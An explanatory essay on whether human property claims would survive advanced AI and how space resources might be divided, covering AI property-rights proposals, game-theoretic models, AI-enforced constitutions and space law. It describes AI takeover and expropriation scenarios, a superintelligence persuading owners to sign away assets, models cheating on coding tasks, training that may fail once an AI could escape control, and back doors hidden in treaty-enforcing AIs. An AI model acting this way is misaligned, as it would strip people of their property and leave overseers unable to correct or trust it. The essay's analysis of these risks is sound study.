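A house deed works partly because the police will remove a trespasser. But the police can't guard every house, so the deed also relies on most people leaving other people's houses alone. They do this partly because they expect the same in return. Breaking a general rule against taking property also does harm, because people who fear they will be next stop working and investing.

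Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, puts most weight on the damage that expropriation would do to trust in property. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. His example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi grants that Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason they leave Alaska alone is that taking everything would destroy trust in property across the country.

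In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi says that after the Bolsheviks confiscated most of Russia's land and factories, industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so confiscation probably wasn't the only cause.

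Assadi calls secure property a focal point, meaning an arrangement people settle on because each expects the others to. He doesn't think respect for it comes from human instinct, since hunter-gatherers typically ridicule and ostracise a skilled hunter who refuses to share his kills, and sometimes murder him. If people respect large private holdings because of incentives instead, AIs might respect them for the same reasons.

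However, governments have often taken one group's property without frightening everyone else. When Georgia distributed Cherokee land by lottery, for example, the winners could sell at once to buyers who evidently trusted the new titles. The rule that people are afraid to break may protect only owners they regard as like themselves.

### Power and title

Sceptics argue that human property claims would not hold against a much more powerful AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, compares such claims to an index card with "I OWN YOU" written on it in crayon, waved at the sea. A deed is an entry in a government database, and it matters because the government will back it with force. The Aztecs were rich in gold, but the Spanish were stronger and took it. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, could become more powerful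 than any government. It would then presumably keep the universe for its own purposes rather than hand it to people who might later replace it with another AI, unless its makers had given it a strong reason to hand the universe over.

The AI might not even need to break the law, since it could persuade its owners to sign everything away. If there were many AIs with different goals, they might respect one another's holdings because that takes fewer resources than fighting. But the arrangement might not include humans, just as human law doesn't recognise dogs' territorial markings.

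A benevolent AI would not necessarily help today's shareholders either. If it cared about everybody's interests, it would have little reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it took over.

History supports the sceptics less clearly than the Aztec example suggests. Assadi points out that even the Mongols and the conquistadors did not seize all the property of the peoples they conquered, and that some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. Tasmania is the nearest case he knows to a total expropriation that served the conquerors' interests. Rising seas had cut the Tasmanians off about 12,000 years earlier, and they had since lost most of their technology. European settlers killed many of them in a short war and removed the survivors to a penal colony. He concludes that AIs are more likely to expropriate humans if a powerful, separate AI society suddenly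 meets ours than if AIs join the economy gradually.

### AI that follows the law

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has replied to sceptics that AI might follow the rules its developer gave it rather than pursue its own ends or impose its own idea of justice. He agrees that the survival of property isn't obvious and defends it only as one of several possible outcomes.

AI companies already publish specifications that their models are supposed to follow. Alexander expects future versions to contain the sort of instructions an employer would give a good remote worker, such as to serve users well, obey national law and defer to a corporate board. If training models to follow these specifications still works on a superintelligence, officials and company boards will stay in their posts and ask it for advice. Money could keep its value, partly because the people in charge would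 be rich and partly because nobody would have time to design a replacement during the transition.

Alexander also thinks it would be hard for a chief executive to take such an AI for himself. The executive would have to write his ambition into a public document or persuade the staff who train the model to deceive everyone else. In his essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander says he expects AI to take orders instead of using its own moral judgment, because companies and governments always have an interest in telling it to follow them.

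Critics have answered that present models don't follow their specifications reliably, and some cheat on programming tasks. Training can teach a model to obey rules in familiar situations without ensuring that it would still obey them once it could escape control. The rules are meant for systems that answer users' requests and hardly cover what an AI should do if it could overthrow a government.

Other critics think a coup would be easier than Alexander supposes. Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people to important posts, and executives can influence who sits on the board that their AI obeys. They could also change the specification at the last moment, in steps that each look harmless. Or a whole company might turn its AI against the rest of the world, in which case no one inside would need to be deceived.

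Even an orderly transition might push shareholders aside. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write, an oversight committee controls the most powerful AI. A critic reads this committee as a new ruling class that makes shareholders irrelevant. Alexander replies that wealth still exists at the end of the story, because a group drawn from the existing elite would have some of the same reasons to keep money as that elite has now. If such a group shared the AI's output among its members, it could divide it in proportion to their existing shareholdings. But members with few shares would presumably prefer an equal split, and no member would gain by including outside shareholders.

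### Giving AIs property of their own

Assadi's proposal is meant to work even if AIs have goals that their makers do not want. He would let AIs with lasting goals earn wages, refuse work, make contracts and own land, shares and bonds. An AI that owned property would have something to lose if it undermined property rights in general. He adds that companies would have to train AIs that chose to repay the cost of creating them, which would give companies a commercial reason to make AIs share the companies' goals.

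In the interview, Filan objects that AIs could distinguish between those who produce something and those who produce nothing. Humans might by then live entirely off rents and dividends, so AIs could take everything from them without any productive AI feeling threatened.

Assadi replies that every AI may expect to become obsolete too. Suppose there are three generations of AI, and the newest is the most capable. The oldest still does useful work today, but one day it will have only its savings. If it helps to expropriate humans for being useless, it sets a precedent that its successors can use against it. Filan observes that this argument depends on AI progress continuing and on new AIs differing meaningfully from old ones. If engineers can keep upgrading an old AI, it has less to fear. Assadi asks why they couldn't upgrade humans too, though Filan suspects that AIs would be easier to modify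 because engineers can inspect them more closely.

The argument also fails if AIs have something better to coordinate on than the existing system. Assadi considers three alternatives:

- **Property for a single superintelligence.** One AI that could defeat everyone else would need no general rule. Assadi thinks this would require AI to improve its own software explosively while the supply of chips stayed fixed, and he puts the chance of that at 5 to 10 percent.
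- **Property for the best coordinators.** AIs might cooperate so well among themselves that they had no use for rules that include humans. Assadi expects them to keep some of the usual problems, such as private information and promises that nobody can enforce. He also notes that Amazon coordinates far better than a man selling ice cream on a beach, and yet the man's property is safe.
- **Property for AIs alone.** Assadi thinks mixed coalitions of humans and AIs are at least as natural as a division between the two, unless humans deny AIs any rights and so give them a common cause.

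His comparison with Amazon is weak, because the same courts and police protect both the company and the ice-cream seller, and neither could overthrow them. The 5 to 10 percent is a personal estimate from around the start of 2026. Assadi says his proposal is more useful if progress is slower, so anyone who thinks an explosion is more likely should have less confidence in the proposal.

### Trade in place of war

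In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) reach a similar proposal through game theory, modelling humans and AIs as two players with the same options. Under present law, an AI is its owner's property, and the owner may delete or retrain it. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's therefore has a reason to resist, and humans have a reason to attack it before it does.

| What the players do | Payoffs under present law | Payoffs if AIs can make contracts |
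|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| One attacks | 5,000 to the attacker, 0 to the other | 5,000 to the attacker, 0 to the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each, after enough trades |

Under present law, the players face a prisoner's dilemma. A player who attacks gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other does not. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked. A contract not to fight would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after one side had destroyed the other.

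A right against deletion would help only in some cases. In the model, it raises the payoff of an AI that obeys exploitative humans from 0 to 1,500 and leaves the humans 3,500. The AI then prefers obedience to mutual war, which would give it 1,000. The arrangement holds only if the AI gets more than that 1,000 and humans keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving an obedient AI alone. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division could meet both conditions. Such a right is also hard to trust, because whatever it gives the AI comes out of humans' share.

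Contracts between humans and AIs can benefit both sides. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain that small. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have more than 5,000 and peace is better for each than attacking. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a player who expects to be attacked should still attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal rights for AIs would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

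These totals count a distant trade as much as the next one. Unless discounting is mild, no number of trades would be enough, although Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more trades were needed. If each trade is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06 percent. That limit is equivalent to a discount rate of about 20 percent a year if trades happen daily, but only 0.7 percent a year if they happen monthly.

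The model also assumes that trade has no known end. The reason to keep the peace is the value of future trades, so an AI that expects no more of them has no reason to spare its trading partners, even if it has already made 1,667 trades.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal works in the long run only while human labour is worth buying. They think comparative advantage could keep it worth buying well after AIs surpass humans at every task. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do it in an hour. Similarly, an AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live. But an AI short of energy would rather use the energy that keeps people alive itself. Under full automation, AIs would no longer have this reason for peace. Assadi's argument would still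 apply, since it doesn't depend on AIs wanting human labour.

Peace might also leave humans with very little. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war between humans and an AI would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side would expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each of them more than that. If the AI instead had a 99 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent, the AI would expect about 98 percent from fighting. Unless future trade were valuable, it would then accept peace only if humans kept no more than about 2 percent.

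### Title without control

Mowshowitz doubts that AI property rights would leave humans with much even if every AI respected the law. He argues that in a fully automated economy, the best returns would go to AIs whose task was to earn them, so AIs that could own capital would eventually own all of it. If AIs could not own anything, they would have trouble doing business, and the property system might stop working. He also thinks that if humans lost their wealth too slowly, AIs might agree to take it while respecting one another's property. He says rich groups without power have often lost their wealth this way throughout history.

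His first point follows from compound growth, since an investor who keeps earning higher returns eventually overtakes one who started with more. AI investors might do much better than humans, and they would not need to pay for food or housing. People could narrow the gap by hiring AIs to invest for them, but they would still have living costs. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to copy or improve themselves without oversight, which could slow the growth of AIs' wealth but probably not stop it.

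People could also lose control while still legally owning their shares. Writers call this gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step without a war or coup. In Jan Kulveit's version, which Mowshowitz summarises, the human shares of capital and useful military force fall toward zero. Humans can then no longer make effective threats, and they lose control of the state. Alexander's essay describes a related argument that governments have served their citizens partly because a strong economy needed educated workers, who could then demand democracy and a share of the wealth. Cheap AI labour would remove that pressure.

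Suppose a family owns a thousandth of a company whose managers, lawyers and auditors are all AIs. The family can't follow the accounts, so it lets an AI adviser cast its votes. Legislators no longer depend on the family's work or taxes, and they change company law on the advice of other AIs. The family might collect dividends for centuries without influencing anything the company does. In that case, the first division of shares would still determine who was rich, but it would hardly affect how the company used its resources.

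This outcome isn't inevitable. Shareholders already rely on managers whose work they can't check in detail, and a faithful AI adviser could make checking easier. The argument is strongest if the advisers have goals of their own, or if competition favours companies that ignore their human owners.

### AI as an enforcer

AI could also make property rights far more durable. In the Forethought essay on path dependence, MacAskill summarises a scenario from *AGI and Lock-in*. A dominant government or alliance trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to aim to enforce it. All military and police robots obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes. The government stores copies of the AGI in several places so no single attack can destroy it. As working versions learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that their goals have not changed. MacAskill compares this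 with calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

Such a constitution could contain a register of who owns what. Enforcing it would not depend on owners being useful or able to defend themselves, or on AIs fearing for their own property.

Copies protect well against accidents. Suppose ten sites each have an independent 1 percent chance of destruction every year, and operators replace any lost copy at the end of the year. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10^20. But the copies share any flaw in the original. If a common error or a hostile takeover had a 1 in 10,000 chance of defeating the whole system each year, the system would have an even chance of surviving about 6,900 years. For an even chance of surviving 200,000 years, that annual risk would have to stay below about 1 in 290,000.

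MacAskill thinks two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey it. He expects this to be possible in principle once researchers can read an AI's goals from its internal workings. Assadi is more doubtful. He warns that if rival parties jointly designed "treaty bots", AIs that enforce an agreement, one party could hide a back door that a less skilled party would fail to find. Enforcing a treaty between star systems would be harder because of the distances.

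### What happens to existing claims

| Scenario | Existing claims |
|---|---|
| A misaligned AI with no need for humans takes over | They end, perhaps along with their owners. |
| Misaligned AIs share a legal system with humans | They may survive, but the human share of wealth probably shrinks. |
| A person or small group seizes control through AI | They survive only if the winners find them useful. |
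| AI obeys existing law and institutions | They continue, subject to tax and changes in the law. |
| AI acts on its own ethical judgment | The AI may redistribute wealth, at once or gradually. |

Today's owners do best if AI obeys the law, but even then their holdings may not last, because an AI that strictly enforced the law would enforce new wealth taxes as well as existing property titles. Alexander thinks voters who tolerate large fortunes today may be less generous toward immortal, unemployed plutocrats, and that enough tax would eventually make everyone equal. He finds this outcome "pretty likely". Mowshowitz also expects massive redistribution if voters keep meaningful control.

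Alexander suggests that a benevolent AI acting on its own ethical judgment could let the rich enjoy their status for a generation or two so that they did not feel robbed. But he doubts that companies or governments would give an AI this much freedom.

A coup or a redistribution would create a new allocation, and whoever made it could use AI to enforce it. Early allocation could therefore shape the far future even if every present claim failed, but the allocation that lasted might not exist yet. A rule agreed today for dividing unowned star systems would face the same risks as a share certificate, because it would also need the support of whoever held power when the first probes arrived.

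## Why might the first division of space last longest?

A rule for dividing the stars would need powerful supporters when the first probes left, but it might need fewer once the probes arrived, because distance would protect the settlements from one another. Latecomers also could not make more star systems. Distance gives much less protection around our own Sun, so a contest for its energy would go differently from a contest for other stars.

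### The contest for sunlight

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10^26 watts in all directions, and about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of that falls on Earth:

(3.8 × 10^26) / (1.7 × 10^17) ≈ 2.2 billion

A company that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output would have about two million times as much solar power as the whole Earth receives. It could do this with a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Robots would mine asteroids to build the collectors, and the collectors would power more mining.

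Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, treats the contest for the Sun's energy as the second of three stages at which one actor could take control of the long-run future. The first is a contest for Earth, fought with AI or self-replicating machines, and the third is a race for the rest of the galaxy. Stone guesses that the first stage settles about 70 percent of the long-run future and the second about 30 percent, which leaves almost nothing for the third. Whoever dominated the Sun's energy could stop rivals from launching probes, and if nobody did, there would probably be too many competitors for any of them to win the galaxy. These guesses concern control by a single actor. If several actors shared the Sun, the division of the stars among them would still be undecided.

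A swarm of solar collectors that builds itself grows exponentially, so a small delay can leave a rival far behind. In Stone's model, the first mover's collectors cover 80 times their original area after four years. A rival that started then with the same technology would have to invest 80 times as much to match it, or $40 billion instead of $500 million. If the rival invests only $500 million and both swarms grow at the same rate until together they catch all the sunlight, the first mover ends up with 80/81 of it, or about 99 percent, without attacking anyone. The rival cannot then catch up by growing faster, because no free sunlight is left.

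The advantage shrinks quickly if rivals react sooner. On the same assumptions, a one-year lead gives the first mover 75 percent of the sunlight, and a one-month lead 52 percent. Any country with self-replicating machines could work this out, so it would hardly wait four years to begin. Stone thinks there is perhaps a 20 percent chance that someone could hide the early work, since thin collectors are almost invisible edge-on and an asteroid-mining business would be good cover.

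A first mover might also try to stop rivals from reaching space. *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance*, a podcast episode from Forethought (2026), considers whether the United States could do this, given that SpaceX might provide around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. It also covers possible responses by rivals, including jamming, hacking, firing lasers from the ground and striking launch sites. These might well succeed near Earth. In *Offensive Dominance in Space*, Brian Goodman argues that current military technology favors attackers in space.

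Even a finished swarm would not be secure, because a latecomer could build collectors closer to the Sun and shade the older ones. The first mover could respond by moving closer still, up to the point where collectors would overheat. Lasting superiority without war therefore requires either a very long lead or rivals who accept the result.

### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) conclude in *Eternity in six hours* that launching probes to every galaxy within reach would use about as much energy as the Sun gives off in six hours.

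Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that machines can do any task that can be done. The only payload a probe then needs is a replicator, a small machine that lands on an asteroid and builds everything else from local material. An acorn weighing one gram can grow into a tree that makes more acorns, so they think 30 grams is reasonable for a replicator with an AI and manipulator arms. A launcher at home accelerates the probe, which carries a rocket only for braking.

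The braking rocket accounts for most of the probe's mass, because it has to slow down its own unused fuel along with the replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg consider three designs, each launched at a different speed. The one that brakes with nuclear fusion would weigh 15 tonnes and travel at 80 percent of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy would be about 9 × 10^20 joules, as much as the Sun emits in 2.4 millionths of a second. Six hours of the Sun's output would launch about nine billion such probes if no energy were lost.

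The result depends heavily on the replicator weighing only 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tons as a reasonable upper limit, based on a detailed design from 1980. For a given speed and rocket, launch mass rises in proportion to the replicator's mass, so a 500-ton replicator would need about 17 million times as much energy, or roughly 11,000 years of the Sun's entire output instead of six hours. A civilisation would also need to build a Dyson swarm before it could use the Sun's output. By Stone's account, the plan in *Eternity in six hours* takes Mercury apart over 31 years and mines 99 percent of the material in the last four.

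The expansion of the universe limits how far any probe can go. Distances between widely separated galaxies are now growing by about 7 percent every billion years, so the gap ahead of a probe stretches while the probe crosses it. If that rate stayed constant, light leaving today could reach only galaxies that are now within about 14 billion light years. Probes reach less far, because they start slower than light and expansion reduces their speed relative to the galaxies they pass. In this simple model, a probe launched at speed v covers a fraction of light's range equal to

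(γ − 1) / (γv/c), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. Cubing that fraction gives the share of the galaxies.

| Braking rocket | Launch speed | Launch mass | Range compared with light | Share of the galaxies light could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antimatter | 99% of light speed | 5 kg | 87% | 65% |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 50% | 13% |
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 27% | 2% |

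The fastest probes could therefore claim about five times as many galaxies as the fusion probes and more than thirty times as many as the fission ones. Waiting to launch would lose far fewer galaxies than using slower probes. Each year of delay puts about one galaxy in five billion out of reach, so a thousand-year delay would lose about one in five million. The only strong reason to hurry would be that someone else might launch first.

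### Would defence really win?

MacAskill's case for permanence rests on defence dominance, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. In the Forethought essay on path dependence, he accepts that periods of defence dominance have always ended on Earth, because new weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches. But a civilisation that had already invented everything useful would have no new weapons left to invent. If defence had the advantage at that point, it would keep it, and owners would lose star systems only by choosing to give them up.

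Even if owners later traded or gave away some systems, he expects the first division to shape the final one very strongly. Trade between stars might also be rare. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay on governing space, describes a hypothetical bargain between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl will devote some resources to a kind of happiness that Andy values, and Andy will run digital copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl will have kept his side of the bargain for two million years before he finds out. Owners who foresee this risk will make fewer deals, so more stars will stay with whoever received them first.

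For the military premise, most of the argument comes from one essay. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, who blogs as Beren (2025), imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, each home to a civilisation with mature technology and control of its whole galaxy. The attacker has three main weapons:

- Lasers arrive without warning and could destroy a planet in an instant. But the attacker has to aim using light that left the target 2.5 million years ago, and the beam needs another 2.5 million years to get there. It can hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but not settlements that change course at random.
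- Missiles travelling near the speed of light can steer toward moving targets. A defender who saw one launched at 90 percent of light speed would have over 250,000 years to prepare. It would only need to blind the missile and push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it.
- Invasion ships have to slow down, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years. They would then face an enemy with all its industry close by.

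Beren concludes that an attacker would probably use more resources in the war than it could gain by winning. A prepared defender would also lose efficiency, since it would have to scatter its population and computers instead of gathering them around stars.

An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that a laser beam spreads with distance. By the standard formula, an infrared beam from a mirror 1,000 km wide would be tens of millions of kilometres across at Andromeda. Concentrating it on a target a few hundred kilometres across would require a mirror, or a linked array of mirrors, wider than half the distance from Earth to the Sun. The critique still predicts that defence will win, because the beam's spread hurts the attacker most.

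But MacAskill's argument concerns star systems, and Beren thinks attack and defence are much more evenly balanced between neighbouring stars. Suppose a settlement changes its speed by one metre per second just after the light showing its position has left. By the time a laser arrives from Andromeda, the settlement will be about a thousand times as far off its expected path as Earth is from the Sun. If the laser comes from a star four light years away, the settlement will be only about 250,000 km off, less than the distance to the Moon. The defender would have under six months' warning of a missile from that star, even if it saw the launch.

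Stone also thinks the defender has the advantage between star systems, and guesses that it would need only about a fifth of the attacker's resources, or perhaps as little as a twentieth. Even if that is right, small owners might not be safe. If two powers divided a region of space, the smaller would need at least a sixth of it to be secure under the first estimate, and about a twenty-first under the second. An initial allocation that gave one power 99 percent could therefore end in sole ownership, while a more even division could last. A related objection in the critique is that Beren assumes two equal sides.

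Newly settled systems would be the easiest to capture. Stone expects attackers to have the advantage when two groups reach a system within a few years of each other, because neither has had time to build defences. Beren also expects short wars early in a galaxy's settlement. So arriving first is not enough to create a lasting claim, and force may still change the first division for some decades after the first landing.

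### Can faster probes overtake early ones?

The first probe to launch may not be the first to arrive. A probe travelling at half the speed of light takes 5 million years to reach Andromeda. A rival travelling at 99 percent of light speed could leave 2.4 million years later and still get there first. For a star four light years away, the rival would have to leave within about four years of the first probe. The farther the destination, the more a probe's speed matters compared with its launch date.

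Small increases in speed also save a lot of time over such distances. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent of light speed shortens the trip to Andromeda by about 23,000 years. If the probe carries an antimatter rocket for braking, the faster trip takes about 27 times as much launch energy. A group in no danger of losing the race would have little reason to use that much more energy. Two groups racing under a first-claim rule might both use it, and then try for 99.99 percent.

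In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson models this kind of competition as natural selection among colonists. Nothing travels faster than light, so people behind the frontier can't restrain those ahead of them, and the frontier eventually fills with whoever spreads best, regardless of what they want the resources for. Suppose, for illustration, that each colony of one culture sends out two successful probes and devotes the rest of its resources to art and science, while each colony of another culture uses nearly everything it has to send ten. If each culture starts with one colony, the first founds 32 new colonies in the fifth round and the second founds 100,000.

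In such a race, the first owners could keep every star they claimed and still have only a tiny share of the total. Defence dominance would then let the fastest spreaders keep what they had won permanently. Forethought warns that this could favour those with "locust" values, who aim only to acquire and consume. But it is unsure how much a race would waste, or whether anyone could quickly harvest most of a star's energy to launch probes.

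*Eternity in six hours* calculates that one star's energy output could send probes directly to every reachable galaxy, without going through a chain of colonies. If this is right, there would be fewer rounds of selection, and whoever controlled the launchers around the Sun would decide much of the race between galaxies. This would make Stone's second stage more important.

### Do distant colonies stay loyal?

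Suppose a company on Earth sends a probe to Andromeda and registers the galaxy as its property. The machines that arrive control all the local resources, and news of what they do takes 2.5 million years to reach the company. If they stop following instructions, sending anyone to enforce the claim would take at least as long again, and the expedition would face defenders with the industry of a whole galaxy. Defence dominance protects whoever holds a place, including a colony that is disloyal to its founders.

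MacAskill expects probes to build radio telescopes on arrival so that they can receive further instructions. Whether they obey would depend on how their makers designed them, so the makers' influence would last mainly through the goals and rules they put in the probes. These might be protected in the same way as the AI-enforced constitution MacAskill describes for Earth. He thinks the survival of values matters much more than whether a particular person or regime stays in power. A guest on 80,000 Hours argues that people may want to settle some things for all their descendants while everyone is still near Earth, because they will one day be too dispersed to coordinate.

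Even very reliable design would allow many failures across a galaxy. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars. If all of them were settled and one system in a million departed from its founders' plans, about 250,000 systems would do so. These failures would hardly change who owns what, because almost all of the original division would survive, but they would matter a great deal if a single system could harm all the others.

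### What if others are out there?

The first division may include aliens as well as people. MacAskill thinks there is roughly an even chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if all life on Earth died out. If they are already on their way, they will presumably keep whatever they reach first. Human settlers would then have less to divide, and the groups with the most distant claims would lose the most.

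Older civilisations could also intervene. Beren points out that Earth is an easy target for anyone with mature technology, because its orbit is predictable, and that life here has been visible from other galaxies for hundreds of millions of years. Nobody has attacked in all that time, which is some evidence that no hostile power is nearby. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that civilisations in millions of other galaxies could have reached our galaxy by now, but nobody has seen any sign of them.

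Rob Wiblin, discussing Beren's analysis in a podcast, expects a settlement phase of only a few million years to determine almost entirely who holds the universe's resources in the long run. This is plausible for whole galaxies, but less certain for individual star systems, where attackers and defenders are more evenly matched. Whether the people who sent the probes keep control of what they claimed also depends on whether machines they can no longer reach stay loyal to them.

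### A guard on every probe

In August 2026 Forethought proposed that every probe leaving the solar system should carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" AI to enforce a common code. The idea comes from a supplement on space governance to the scenario *AI 2040*. The philosopher Robert Nozick used the name for a state that protects only its citizens' safety, property and contracts.

The proposal addresses a weakness of defence dominance. If nobody can conquer a star system, nobody can stop its rulers from doing terrible things there. They might create enormous numbers of suffering minds or join a wasteful race for territory. If physics allows it, they might set off a process that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Punishing them afterward would be slow or impossible, so Forethought argues that enforcement must be present in every system from the start.

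Each nightwatchman would remain more powerful than anyone else in its colony. It would inspect large computers and factories, stop anyone from building forbidden weapons, and allow probes to leave only with a copy of itself on board. It could also enforce contracts, which would solve Earl's problem with Andy, and perhaps collect taxes for shared projects. Inhabitants would otherwise govern themselves. Legitimate authorities could update the nightwatchmen, for instance after a vote to forbid something new, but updates would take millions of years to reach other galaxies.

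By protecting property, the code would make the first division last longer. An owner with a hundredth of the stars could keep her share for as long as the nightwatchmen worked, even if she were too weak to resist a neighbour who owned the rest. The nightwatchmen could also make a colony honour its founders' claims. They would preserve any unfairness in the original division as well.

Forethought acknowledges that adopting the code would be a lock-in event. A code that was too broad and too hard to change could block moral progress, while one that was too narrow or too easy to change would let dangerous groups get around it. Forethought therefore suggests delaying settlement until people have thought carefully about the rules, and preferably until technology is nearly mature. Even over thousands of years, cosmic expansion would put very little of the reachable universe out of reach. But a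 delay works only if everyone who could launch a probe agrees to wait.

A shared fault is another danger. If all the nightwatchmen were identical, one bug could turn every settlement's most powerful machine against it. Using several designs would limit the damage but make it more likely that at least one design was faulty. If each of ten independent designs had a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one was faulty would be nearly 10 percent, compared with 1 percent for a single design.

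The required surveillance could be extensive, and some people would place less value on a future under permanent watch. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies too far apart to affect one another, but then nothing would prevent a galaxy's rulers from causing suffering inside it. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal if nobody could guarantee that the machines would enforce only the narrow code.

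## Who may claim resources in space under present law?

No country may lawfully claim a star, a planet or an asteroid as its territory. The *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, usually called the Outer Space Treaty, has banned such claims everywhere in outer space since 1967. But it leaves open whether anyone may own the ice, metal or energy they take from these places.

### What the treaty says

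Article I of the Outer Space Treaty lets every country use space and requires that this use benefit all countries. Article II forbids countries to appropriate any part of space, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or "by any other means". Article VI makes each government responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them.

Lunar Embassy, a business that sells plots on the Moon, relies on Article II mentioning only national appropriation. In TASS's *US cannot claim Moon under its international obligations*, the company calls this a loophole that lets individuals claim what governments can't. That reading is hard to sustain because Article VI requires private ventures in space to have a government's approval. A deed to lunar land would also be worth little unless some government enforced it, and enforcing it would arguably be national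 appropriation by other means.

Under Article VIII, equipment such as a lander or a base still belongs to its owner after it reaches the Moon. But owning a station gives no title to the ground beneath it, as a Russian space investor says in TASS's *No state can appropriate the Moon under international law*. He was responding to President Trump, who had declared "The Moon is ours" in a September 2026 post.

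The dispute is over extraction. Supporters of mining often compare space to the high seas, which nobody owns, although a crew owns the fish it catches. According to The Space Review's *Space mining*, the United States similarly holds that extraction is lawful as long as no country exercises sovereignty over the mine, but acknowledges that other countries disagree. Norway and Austria prefer to borrow from the law of the deep seabed, and Belgium wants guarantees that all countries will share the profits. Critics can also point out that Article II bars appropriation by "use", and that a mined-out deposit is gone for everyone else.

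The comparison with fishing works less well when one owner can take nearly everything. Suppose a company surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. It would own the collectors under Article VIII and, if the American argument extends to sunlight, the energy they caught. It could then take almost all the sunlight without claiming any territory. Other countries could object under Article IX, which requires "due regard" for their interests, but the treaty sets no limit on how much anyone may use.

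### Rival rules for mining

The Moon Agreement of 1979 declares the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind". It bars anyone from owning them while they are still in place, and commits its members to set up an international system for sharing the benefits once mining is about to become feasible. But fewer than twenty countries have joined, none of them a major space power, and Saudi Arabia left in 2024.

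Several countries have instead passed laws of their own.

| Law | What it provides | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | Citizens and companies own, and may sell, what they extract | They must respect the country's international obligations |
| Luxembourg, 2017 | Companies can own space resources | The company must be based in Luxembourg and have a minister's approval |
| United Arab Emirates, 2019 | Permits cover acquiring, selling and transporting resources | The cabinet sets the terms |
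| Japan, 2021 | A licensed company owns what it extracts under an approved plan | The government normally publishes the plan |

None of these laws requires miners to share the proceeds with other countries. Luxembourg accepts foreign-owned companies, so a firm that dislikes its own government's terms may be able to register there. A UN official quoted in Daily Tribune's *UN official tackles space law challenges at UP* (2026) adds Brazil to the list. Brian Israel argues in *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking* that the American law matters less for its content than as a sign that who makes space law is changing.

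The United States has spread its reading of the law through the Artemis Accords, which it launched with seven other countries in 2020. These non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and beyond state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. Vietnam became the 78th signatory in October 2026, according to NASA, but China and Russia have not signed. More than 110 countries have ratified the Outer Space Treaty, according to International Business Times' *Who Owns the Moon?*

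The accords also provide for safety zones. A landing rocket can blast dust into a neighbour's equipment, so a country may announce an area around its operations and ask others to coordinate before entering. The zone should be no larger than the operation needs and end when the operation does. But a permanent base could need one indefinitely, and useful sites are scarce. The United States plans a permanent outpost by 2032 near the lunar south pole, where shadowed craters hold ice. A country that arrived first could therefore keep others away from the best ice for decades without owning the ground.

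### The United Nations draft

A working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is trying to agree on common principles for space mining. Its chair, Steven Freeland, published a consolidated draft in September 2026. Ünüvar (2026) reports in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* that the draft selects, combines or removes the alternatives in earlier versions. He thinks the principles could become the foundation of international law on space resources, although they would not be binding.

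The hardest question is whether extracting space resources amounts to national appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) quotes a proposed principle, close to the wording of the Artemis Accords, that extraction "does not inherently constitute" national appropriation. The group had still not reached a common understanding on this principle, and some of the bracketed text would have made it subject to other principles.

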